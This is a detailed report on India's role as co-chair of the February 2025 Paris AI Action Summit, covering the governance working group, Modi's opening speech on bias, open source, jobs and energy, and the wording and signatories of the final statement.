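# Narendra Modi as co-chair of the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

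## How India became co-chair and what its officials did

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron chaired it jointly with Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India. It was the third summit in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024. Britain had co-hosted the Seoul meeting with South Korea, but India was the first developing country to share leadership of a summit in the series.

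The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit" and dealt mainly with the dangers of the most advanced AI models. France wanted a broader event. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained its aims to French deputies on 5 February 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). Macron had decided to hold the summit more than a year earlier, after Bletchley. The organisers wanted to make AI concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education, and to gain international recognition for France and Europe in AI. USISPF, a business group that promotes ties between the United States and India, noted in *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) that the summit's name no longer included the word "safety", though the hosts in Seoul had already dropped it by calling their meeting the AI Seoul Summit.

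The Paris programme had five themes: trust in AI, global governance, innovation and culture, the future of work, and AI in the public interest. The safety and security of models remained on the programme under trust in AI, which also covered malicious use and the manipulation of information. Public interest AI meant shared data, open models and tools that any state or organisation could reuse.

### From guest to co-chair

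India was first publicly described as a guest at the summit. Modi and Macron met on 18 November 2024 at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro. *Prime Minister meets with President of France* (2024), the Indian readout from the Embassy of India in Paris, says that Modi "welcomed the initiative" of Macron to organise the summit, and does not mention chairing it. The next day Macron said that he had invited India, China and the United States, and that Modi had already confirmed, according to The Connexion's *Trump and Musk invited to an AI summit in France, says Macron*.

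At a press briefing on 12 December 2024, French presidency officials still described India as one of 90 invited countries, though one with which they were "working very closely" on the preparations, according to ANI's *India very important country; invited for AI Action Summit* (2024). On 15 January 2025, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, told reporters after a cabinet meeting that India would co-chair the summit. Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025), which carries the AFP news agency's story, gives no reason for the choice.

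India's title of co-chair became public less than four weeks before the summit opened, though France and India may well have agreed on it earlier in private. A joint declaration by Canada and France of 26 September 2024 already lists all five of the summit's themes (Government of Canada, 2024). If Indian officials helped to shape those themes, they did so as participants in the preparations, before anyone had publicly called India a co-chair.

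### Why the two governments paired up

The reasons French officials gave were for wanting India closely involved, not specifically for making it co-chair. The presidency told ANI in December that India mattered for "its potential to make a concrete impact on people's lives". Macron told French ambassadors in January that the summit would allow a dialogue with all the powers, and named India among the major nations with "a role to play", as the Free Press Journal reported in *France To Host AI Summit On Feb 11-12, PM Modi To Join*.

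The organisers argued for inclusion more fully in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. By the French count, only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. The organisers also described strong demand from emerging and developing countries for access to AI without giving up their independence. Chappaz told deputies on 18 March 2025 that France had invited countries from the whole world, not only those that develop the well-known models, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). This explains why France would want a large developing country as co-chair, but not why that country was India rather than, say, Brazil.

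Indian officials filled part of that gap by pointing to India's relationship with France. The two countries had marked 25 years of their "strategic partnership" in 2024, with cooperation in defence, space and nuclear energy. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, India's most senior diplomat, told reporters in Paris that it was "only natural" to add AI to the list, according to PTI's *AI Action Summit adds yet another aspect to growing India-France strategic partnership* (2025). Before leaving New Delhi, Misri had said that India's aims for the summit were AI that is "safe, humane, responsible, and trustworthy", equitable access to the technology, data protection, and a smaller technology gap between countries, as recorded in the Consulate General of India in Marseille's *Transcript of Special Briefing by Foreign Secretary on Prime Minister's overseas visit* (2025). When a journalist asked whether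 India would raise reservations about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Misri answered that India preferred "a positive agenda".

Analysts at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, read more into the French invitation than the officials did. They saw it as a sign that the partnership was widening and that alignment on digital regulation was growing at the EU level. The first reading matches what Misri said, but the second is harder to reconcile with India's position in Paris. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), told the same press briefing that existing Indian laws were "sufficient to address" misrepresentation by deepfakes, whereas the EU has written a dedicated law for AI.

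Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry's policy planning centre, spoke in a personal capacity at the hearing of 5 February. Nocetti said that international discussion had paid little attention to the divide between North and South, although workers in poorer countries label much of the data from which the leading companies profit. The remark helps show what a co-chair from the Global South (the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) could add, though Nocetti was not explaining the choice of India.

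### What the position involved

Macron invited Modi to give the opening address at the leaders' plenary session, according to the Embassy of India in Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), and Modi also gave a concluding address. India's preparatory role was less visible and probably took more work. India sat on the summit's steering committee and in all five working groups, and it led the one on international governance jointly with France.

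The steering committee met five times and gave general direction to the groups. The press kit puts its membership at some 40 countries and international institutions; the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) says 30. Day-to-day coordination stayed in French hands. Bouverot and five thematic envoys, one for each group, ran the preparations with a secretariat, and the French foreign ministry coordinated the other ministries. The press kit and the governance group's final statement give these figures for the five groups:

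| Working group | Envoy | Participation as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, workers and experts |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Views from more than 150 organisations in 20 countries |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations, around 30 companies |
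| Global governance | Henri Verdier, with Abhishek Singh of India as co-chair | 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies, 10 civil society organisations |

India was one participant among many in four of the five groups, so a claim about Indian leadership in the preparations has to rest mainly on the fifth.

Krishnan told reporters in Paris that India's role in hosting the summit had been "significant" because it had engaged in all five groups "right from the month of May", which must mean May 2024. The French dates are slightly later. According to the press kit, the groups met regularly from summer 2024, and the public interest group from June. The governance group worked for seven months, so it started in about July if it finished shortly before the summit. Krishnan may have been counting from first contacts at the Seoul summit in May or from the first French approaches.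 Either way, Indian officials had been at work for half a year or more when Chappaz made the announcement.

### The governance working group

Singh, who led the group for India, was additional secretary at MeitY, a rank below Krishnan's. Singh was also chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that funds computing power, models, data and skills. Verdier was France's ambassador for digital affairs as well as the summit's governance envoy.

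Canada came forward before India as a partner for France in this group. According to the September 2024 declaration, Canada "has accepted to co-chair the working group on global AI governance". The group's final text names only Singh and Verdier. France may have planned for several co-chairs at first, or India may have taken a place that Canada gave up. It is therefore also unclear when Singh became joint lead.

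The French organisers had set the group a demanding task. They described the existing rules as piecemeal, with the European Union, the G7 and groups of companies each running their own initiatives. They wanted the summit to "clarify and design" a shared framework without creating a single new body to replace those initiatives.

What Singh and Verdier reported at the end was more modest. In the AI Action Summit Working Group's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the two co-chairs describe a map of governance needs, meant to show where existing efforts overlap and where they leave gaps. The map starts from five familiar principles:

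- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

These are the headings of the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, so this part of the map was not new. The group added linguistic and cultural diversity, market structure and democratic access to AI resources. It also added what it called "enablers for progress", meaning public infrastructure, open standards and the spread of skills, which it considered as important to good governance as texts and commitments. The co-chairs summed this up as "Code is law, infrastructure is politics".

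This last point resembles an argument that India makes about its own digital public infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems for identity, payments and documents. It is unclear whether the point came from Singh, because French officials hold similar views on such infrastructure and the text has two signatures.

Singh and Verdier also wrote that the group had understood from the outset that governance "did not systematically mean regulation". Codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, the sharing of good practice and open standards all counted as governance. This broad definition made it easier for 29 states and 7 technology companies to work together, since nobody had to accept the need for binding law to take part, but it also meant that agreeing on "governance" committed them to rather little.

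The group did not resolve the harder questions. One was interoperability, meaning whether different countries' standards and policies can work together so that a company or regulator does not face conflicting demands at every border. Another was how much room international rules should leave for national and regional preferences. The co-chairs called the exchanges on both "important" but "inconclusive". They added their own view that the variety of issues calls for the design of an AI governance *system*, but conceded that the group had not properly debated this. The statement therefore contains only the two officials' opinion on the central item of the French brief.

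The group also compiled a review, called the AI Governance Framework, of the governance initiatives that international organisations, regional bodies and mixed coalitions were already running. It relied on what those organisations declared about themselves. The rapporteurs judged that they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify the declarations, so they decided not to publish the review. They left it with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials who were putting into effect the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement of September 2024 on digital cooperation. The decision was honest, and publishing unchecked self-descriptions under a French and Indian heading could have misled readers. However, it means that outsiders cannot judge the group's largest piece of work.

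The co-chairs recommended reusing their method, which was to agree on what needs governing before designing the institutions to govern it. That order seems sensible. The group got through most of the first step in seven months.

### The roundtables and the panel

Singh had a second channel to the French side. On 25 January 2025, ten days after Chappaz's announcement, Singh and Marc Lamy, the French consul general in Bengaluru, chaired a closed 90-minute meeting at the Indian Institute of Science there. Verdier's deputy, Arthur Barichard, took part, as did people from Indian industry and research and from French technology companies. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, lists the meeting's aims, which included aligning national positions on governance, promoting common terminology and risk inventories, and establishing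 a database of AI incidents.

A second roundtable followed on 10 February at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, as an official side event of the summit. Verdier chaired it with Amit Shukla, who headed the cyber diplomacy division of India's foreign ministry. Participants at the two meetings agreed readily on digital public infrastructure and multilingual models. They disagreed about "sovereign" AI models, which a country builds to depend less on foreign ones. Some saw these as a natural step towards autonomy, while others feared they would split the field into closed national systems. Participants also noted that there is no structured mechanism for arbitration over cross-border data. The larger working group had failed to reach a conclusion on much the same issue. The organisers merged the points from both meetings into one list, so it is unclear what Singh himself argued in Bengaluru.

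Singh also featured in a discussion on "Data for Development" at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which two Indian organisations, CPRG and AI4India, arranged around the summit. It covered the use of AI for the public good, including sustainability and worker training, according to Lokmat Times' *India's Data for AI Agenda shows way forward from Paris Summit* (2025). At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Singh was still chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission and Krishnan was MeitY secretary, according to Northeast Herald's *India to add 20,000 GPUs soon, scale AI compute capacity*.

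### Krishnan, Vaishnaw and the delegation in Paris

Krishnan spoke for the ministry in Paris. At the briefing with Misri on 11 February, he said that the summit had put the opportunities for innovation ahead of the possible harms, and called this a "re-balancing" that suited India and the Global South. The tone differs from Misri's list four days earlier, which had opened with safety and responsibility, although LatestLY's *India keen on innovation-driven AI, its responsible use* (2025) quotes Krishnan as adding that India remained "cognisant of possible harms". Krishnan also presented the co-chairing as a continuation of earlier work. India had brought AI into the G20's discussions, and in 2023 it had chaired the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body. GPAI ministers met informally alongside the Paris summit, where India pressed for a wider GPAI membership.

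Krishnan and Singh worked under Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology. Whether Vaishnaw attended the summit is unconfirmed. The Indian embassy's account of the day does not mention the minister, and Krishnan spoke to the press for the ministry. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was in Paris and met the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, on 10 February to discuss AI among other subjects, according to Ritam Digital's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurates India Energy Week 2025 virtually* (2025).

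Two days after the summit closed, Vaishnaw claimed in a LinkedIn post that India had played a "pivotal role" in shaping the leaders' statement, as Daily Excelsior reported in *India played pivotal role in shaping Paris AI summit leaders' statement*. The post is his only documented contribution. His part in the preparations is harder to establish than that of Singh, whose name is on the governance group's text.

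## What Modi argued in his opening speech

Modi opened the leaders' plenary on 11 February 2025. His audience included US Vice President JD Vance, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, according to MyInd's *PM Modi co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris*. The official text is on PMIndia, the prime minister's website. Modi covered bias, governance, open source, jobs, energy and India's own record, most of them in only a few sentences. He cited no studies and no figure apart from India's population, so most of the evidence for or against his claims comes from other sources.

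### The left-handed writer

Modi began with "a simple experiment". He said an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if a user asks the same app for a picture of someone writing with their left hand, it "will most likely draw someone writing with their Right hand". He said this was because right-handed writers dominate the training data.

An image model learns which visual features tend to go with which words from a huge number of pictures paired with text descriptions. Since most people write with their right hand, the model links the word "writing" to a pen in a right hand. Rizwan (2025), in *Why AI Can’t Show A Left-Handed Person, But Can Fake History*, quotes Himanshu Pandey, a digital anthropologist, who adds that the descriptions often leave out which hand a person is using. The model therefore sees few pictures of left-handed writers, and many of those lack the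 words "left hand" in their descriptions. When a user types those words, they have little effect, and the model follows the stronger link between writing and right hands.

Left-handed writers may be even rarer in photographs than in life. Roughly 10% of people are left-handed, but a Google image search for "people writing" and a search of the stock-photo site Shutterstock turned up none, according to PetaPixel's *Indian Prime Minister Says AI Can’t Generate Images of Left-Handed People Writing* (2025).

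Several people tried Modi's experiment within days. PetaPixel tried it with DALL-E (the image generator inside ChatGPT), Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Grok, and got only right-handed people, including in all four of Grok's pictures. Rizwan got the same result with Meta AI and ChatGPT, as did Business Today (2025) with ChatGPT. A technology influencer named Dhananjay reported it for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to NDTV's *PM Modi Uncovers AI's Big Flaw?*. These informal trials used a handful of images each, and nobody measured a failure rate, but they support Modi's claim that this result was "most likely". PetaPixel's conclusion that image generators "will not make pictures of left-handed people" is too strong for so few images.

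Modi's contrast is slightly inaccurate, because in February 2025 "the same app" often used two models. ChatGPT, for example, used a language model to explain a medical report but passed drawing requests to DALL-E.

### Whether image models still fail

OpenAI replaced DALL-E in ChatGPT with a newer image tool in March 2025, and ChatGPT soon handled unusual requests better. Windows Central reported that the new tool could draw a wine glass filled to the brim, which earlier generators could not do because photographs rarely show one. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) repeated 17 requests from November 2024, giving ChatGPT three tries at each. ChatGPT had failed at eleven of them the first time, and in July 2025 it still failed at four of those. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge,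 but not a bicycle without wheels.

The closest recent parallel to Modi's example is the clock face. Advertisers nearly always photograph watches at ten past ten, and Pandey had already named clocks as a case of the same problem. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks. When the prompt named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 newest models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and they drew all three correctly in only 34% of images. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst, drew every requested time, while Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every dial. Attaching a simple drawing of the right clock faces raised the overall success rate to 75%, so many of the models could draw the unusual hand positions but failed to do so from text alone.

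There is also direct evidence on hands, though not on Modi's exact request. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image with prompts that did not mention a hand. The model drew right-handed people more often in sports scenes, such as pitching a baseball, than in everyday tasks, such as writing notes. Models that interpret images have a related weakness. In *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on body movement seen from a first-person viewpoint, 35 of the 37 models were more accurate on questions about the right hand than the left. Accuracy on left-hand questions ranged from 9.2% to 80.6%, and the gap between hands tended to be smaller for the strongest models.

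Image models also still struggle with requests that contradict common knowledge, at least very hard ones. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) used prompts selected for their difficulty, such as a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. The best dedicated image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 27.8% of the prompts of this kind. A left-handed writer is a much easier request, so the best image models of late 2026 can probably draw one, though some weaker ones probably still default to the right hand.

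### Data sets "free from biases"

Modi's remedy was to "build quality data sets, free from biases". His own example of left-handed writing shows why that is hard to define, since two different data sets could each be called unbiased. If a tenth of the writers in a data set were left-handed, the data would match the population but still contain nine right-handed writers for every left-handed one. If half were left-handed, the model would learn both poses well but overestimate how many people write with their left hand.

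*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the research, separates these two problems. A model has "representation bias" if its output favours some groups over others, and "fidelity bias" if it carries out equivalent requests less accurately for some groups. Modi described something close to fidelity bias, which a data set that exactly mirrors the population would not necessarily fix.

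Another difficulty is that nobody can balance data for a bias they have not thought of. Madras and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than an aggressive one. Automated searches for such patterns are unreliable without statistical safeguards. When the researchers used language models to search, often between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

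Models can also exaggerate the biases in their data. Nield (2026) reports in *'Virtually Absent'* that AI models leave female characters almost entirely out of children's stories, and quotes the view that they are "not only amplifying our human biases" but twisting them. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey of ten years of work, describes balanced data and correction techniques as "partial solutions rather than guarantees". Developers can't obtain data free from all bias, but they can reduce particular biases they have identified and measured, and that would be a reasonable goal for a summit.

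### Governance and access

Modi called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards". He said governance should promote innovation as well as manage "risks and rivalries", and should ensure access for all, especially in the Global South. He said capacities are most lacking there, "be it compute power, talent, data, or the financial resources".

The definition is about as broad as the governance working group's. It gives poorer countries a reason to take part, since a discussion limited to the dangers of the most advanced models offers little to a country that cannot afford to build one. Its weakness is that the three aims can conflict. Wider access to a powerful model also helps people who would misuse it, and Modi did not say which aim should then come first. He named cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes as concerns in a single sentence and proposed no institution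 or rule to deal with them.

His list of shortages is sound. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* reports that training a leading image model takes hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, which concentrates capability in a few large organisations. Most such systems also assume that users write in English. India is an unusual spokesman on the shortage of talent, however. Later in the speech Modi said that India has "one of the world's largest AI talent pools", which few other countries in the Global South could claim.

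### Open source

Modi said that "we must develop open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency". *Open-sourced AI, unbiased datasets are essential* (Aryan, 2025) treated this and Modi's call for unbiased data as the main news of the speech.

The two demands are connected, because outsiders can trace a bias to its source only if they can see how a developer built the model. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) could not determine whether data or design caused the differences between the models, because OpenAI had not disclosed the sources of DALL-E's training images. Stability AI had disclosed them for its Stable Diffusion models. Pinterest was the largest source, and blogs hosted by WordPress supplied about 6.8% of the images. Openness also lets a university or start-up adapt a published model to a local language and run it on its own machines,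 without paying a foreign company for each use or depending on that company's continued goodwill.

Much of what people call open-source AI is only open-weight, though. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, but not the data it learned from. Users can run and modify such a model, but they cannot check that data, so they get less of the transparency Modi had in mind.

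The main objection is about misuse. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall it. Safety training offers little protection in that case. *BadLlama* describes how Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 13B model in 2023 for less than $200.

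How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The benefits of openness easily outweigh the danger for a system that translates crop advice into Marathi, but a single release of a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon might do permanent harm. Modi's sentence applies equally to both.

### Jobs

Modi called the loss of jobs "AI's most feared disruption" but said history shows that "work does not disappear due to technology". He said its nature changes and new kinds of jobs appear, so countries need to invest in training people. Vance, who spoke after Modi, used much of his speech to attack regulation, but he said he appreciated Modi's point about jobs. He argued that AI would make people more productive and "is not going to replace human beings".

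The historical claim is broadly right about economies as a whole. Mechanisation removed most farm work in rich countries without leaving most people unemployed. The claim is less informative about what happens to workers who lose a particular job, or about how long the adjustment takes. In Britain, real wages hardly grew for decades in the early nineteenth century while output per worker rose. The precedent also depends on people moving to tasks that machines could not yet do. If AI learns the new tasks about as fast as people do, history is a poor guide to its effect on employment.

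Early studies of AI's effect on employment have had mixed results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. The American result fits Modi's claim that work changes, but it also suggests that people at the start of their careers are harmed first. Both studies cover a period when models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so neither rules out larger effects since.

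India has more at stake here than most countries, because its technology services companies employ millions of people and traditionally hire large numbers of new graduates for routine programming and support. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of them, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 2% of its staff. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason and blamed a mismatch of skills, which would still mean that those workers had not been retrained in time.

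### The brain and the light bulb

Modi said that AI's "high energy intensity" would require green power, and that models should become efficient "in size, data needs and resource requirements". He contrasted them with the human brain, which can compose poetry and design spaceships "using less power than most lightbulbs".

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Modi's comparison of the brain to a light bulb holds for old incandescent bulbs, which use 40 to 100 watts. A modern LED bulb uses about 9 watts, less than half as much as the brain, and Modi's government has distributed hundreds of millions of LED bulbs since 2015. His larger point, that AI uses far more power than the brain, is still correct. A single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI in 2025, can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains.

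Comparing power alone ignores how long a task takes, and a computer may finish much sooner than a person. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for about 43 seconds. Few people could write a page of competent text in that time. The estimate excludes the energy used to train the model.

Modi's call for smaller models was practical, since developers already shrink models by removing connections, storing numbers less precisely and training a small model to imitate a large one. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* lists all three as ways to run image generators on phones and other small devices. Smaller models can use less electricity per request, but total use may not fall if people make many more requests. The International Energy Agency projected in April 2025 that electricity use by the world's data centres would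 more than double by 2030.

### India's record

Modi then offered India as an example, saying it had built digital public infrastructure "for over 1.4 billion people at a very low cost" and that this was the foundation of its national AI mission. UPI, the payment system, does operate on a large scale, handling about 17 billion transactions in January 2025. The gains have been less even in welfare. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the use of Aadhaar, the identity system, for fingerprint checks on people collecting subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand. The checks did not reduce theft, and some eligible people lost benefits because they had not linked their identity numbers.

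Modi also said that India "leads in AI adoption, and techno-legal solutions on data privacy", meaning privacy rules built into the technology. His example was the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a framework that lets people consent to share their records, for instance with a lender. But India's general data protection law, passed in 2023, was not yet in operation when he spoke. The government issued the final rules only in November 2025 and gave companies further time to comply. Whether India leads in adoption depends on the measure, since its very large number of AI users is partly due to its large population.

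His description of subsidised computing was better supported. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies supply GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and the state pays part of the cost for start-ups and researchers. The mission had secured about 18,000 GPUs by the time of the speech. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026 it had more than 38,000, available at about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, and the government had announced another 20,000. This growth directly addresses the first shortage on Modi's list, but the total is still small by the standards of the leading companies. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis alone had around 200,000 GPUs in 2025.

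Modi said that "India is building its own Large Language Model considering our diversity", referring to the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This was mostly a statement of intent. The IndiaAI Mission had asked for proposals less than two weeks earlier, although BharatGen, a separate, publicly funded project led by universities, was already under way. In April 2025 the government chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build the first model under the mission. Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the New Delhi summit. On this measure India delivered within a year, and it now has several models.

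Building a model in India may not be enough to make it reflect the country's diversity. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that Indian-built models matched Indian values and practices no better than global ones did. In its writing experiment, some of the Indian participants had help from Sarvam-M, an earlier model that Sarvam had adapted from a French one. Essays written with Sarvam-M scored 0.575 for similarity to essays that Indians wrote without AI, and those written with OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.559, a negligible difference. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans celebrate theirs. The models of 2026 may do better, since Sarvam controlled their training from the start, but the result suggests that Modi's concern about training data applies to Indian models too.

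### Machines superior to humans

Near the end of the speech, Modi said that "some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans". He responded that only humans hold "the key to our collective future and shared destiny", and said "that sense of responsibility must guide us".

This could be heard as reassurance that machines will not take control, or as a reminder that people have a duty to prevent that. The line about responsibility favours the second reading. Modi did not say whether he expected such machines, or what governments should do if they came. The dangers he had named earlier all involve people misusing AI, not an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

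People who worry about superior machines would object that Modi assumed what they doubt, that humans would remain in control once much more intelligent systems existed. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Modi did not mention, discussed this loss of control and noted that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. A panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published the report for the summit two weeks earlier.

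The passage attracted much less attention than Modi's example of the left-handed writer. The Embassy of India in Paris left both the passage and the argument about jobs out of its summary of the speech.

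## The Paris statement: what it says, who signed and who refused

The French presidency, known as the Élysée, published the summit's final text on 11 February 2025, the day Modi spoke. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six short paragraphs, and most of the substance is in the third. There the signatories affirmed six priorities:

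- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that benefit work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance

The statement then lists three actions. Nine countries, including India, had founded a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" (launched as Current AI) to support projects in data, models, computing power and skills. Participants had discussed AI and energy, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency. They also recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The last two actions are mainly ways of gathering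 information. The signatories also opposed market concentration, but none of the three actions addresses it.

In the fourth paragraph, on governance, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue and an independent scientific panel on AI. UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact. The signatories also called for a "global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

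The fifth paragraph, on trust and safety, is only three sentences long. The signatories accepted that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments launched there. The only danger the paragraph names is to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. The signatories promised to keep addressing that risk and to continue work on transparency.

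A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits, so it does not cover weapons. The statement is also non-binding, and EU member states approved it as such on 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Signing did not oblige a government to join the public-interest platform, the most concrete project in the text. Italy reserved the right to decide later whether to join because there were "not enough details about it available".

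### India's part in the wording

In the LinkedIn post in which he claimed a "pivotal role" for India, Vaishnaw also listed five themes that the statement emphasised, according to Daily Excelsior. Four of them roughly match priorities in the text, and Modi's speech touched on all six priorities:

| Priority in the statement | Modi's speech | Vaishnaw's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accessibility | Access for all, especially in the Global South | Greater access to AI infrastructure |
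| Open, safe and trustworthy AI | Open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency | Responsible use of AI |
| Innovation without market concentration | Innovation, but not market concentration | Not listed |
| Work and labour markets | Training people as jobs change | Not listed |
| Sustainability | Green power and more efficient models | More diverse and sustainable AI |
| International governance | Collective efforts on governance and standards | Safe and trusted governance |

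Vaishnaw's remaining theme, AI for the public interest, corresponds to the new platform and not to one of the priorities.

The overlap is weaker in the details. The statement contains nothing that corresponds to Modi's call for data sets "free from biases" or his remarks on deepfakes and on machines superior to humans. It uses the phrases "developing countries" and "digital public goods", but not "Global South" or "digital public infrastructure", the terms Indian officials prefer. It also covers human rights law, gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property, which Modi did not discuss.

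Transformer's *Leaked* reproduced a draft of the statement dated 30 January, twelve days before the summit ended. The body of the final text is almost identical. The visible changes are the number of countries taking part and some footnotes, one of which names the nine founders of the platform. Modi's speech therefore cannot have influenced the wording, even where the two agree. If Indian officials shaped the text, they did so before the end of January.

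On 7 February officials in Brussels circulated a third version, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which contains the sentence "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". Both the leaked draft and the final text have a different sentence there, in which the signatories merely take note of discussions in international forums. Perhaps the Council circulated an older version, or perhaps negotiators added the sentence and then removed it.

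That mapping was the main product of the governance working group, which India led jointly with France. Whatever the order of events, the final statement does not include the only sentence in the three versions that referred directly to the group's work.

Other passages suggest French influence. The opening paragraph mentions the "Paris Pact for People and the Planet", an initiative that Macron launched in 2023 and that evidently supplied part of the statement's title. The last paragraph lists coming events, including ones in Kigali and Thailand and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It does not list a summit in India, although the Élysée announced on the day of the statement that India would host the next one. Indian negotiators may have offered to host too late for the draft, but the omission does not suggest that they controlled the text.

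Neither government has published the amendments that countries proposed, so nobody outside the talks can trace a phrase to an Indian official. Indian officials had opportunities to influence the text during the preparations. However, the summit's five themes were already in place in September 2024, and French officials shared many of India's positions. Vaishnaw's claim may be true, but the available evidence supports only the weaker claim that Indian officials helped prepare a statement that largely agreed with their government's views.

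### Counting the signatories

Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 63, mostly because the Élysée issued more than one list.

The first list, attached to the English text, has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green gave the same number of signatory states in *Expert Comment*. The other 15 entries are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

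The Élysée corrected the list in its French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025). This version lists Estonia only once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries. It cuts the 15 other bodies to two, the African Union Commission and the European Union, which replaces the European Commission. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60 names.

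The count then rose to 61 countries, a figure that AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes to the Élysée. Climate Action lists the EU and the African Union Commission in addition to the 61 countries, for a total of 63 signatories, so the increase is more likely to come from late signatures than from counting the two unions as countries. The Élysée had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to the Reuters report by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill.

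The final count is therefore most likely 61 countries and two unions. The French and Canadian lists do not include the last three countries, so only 58 can be checked by name.

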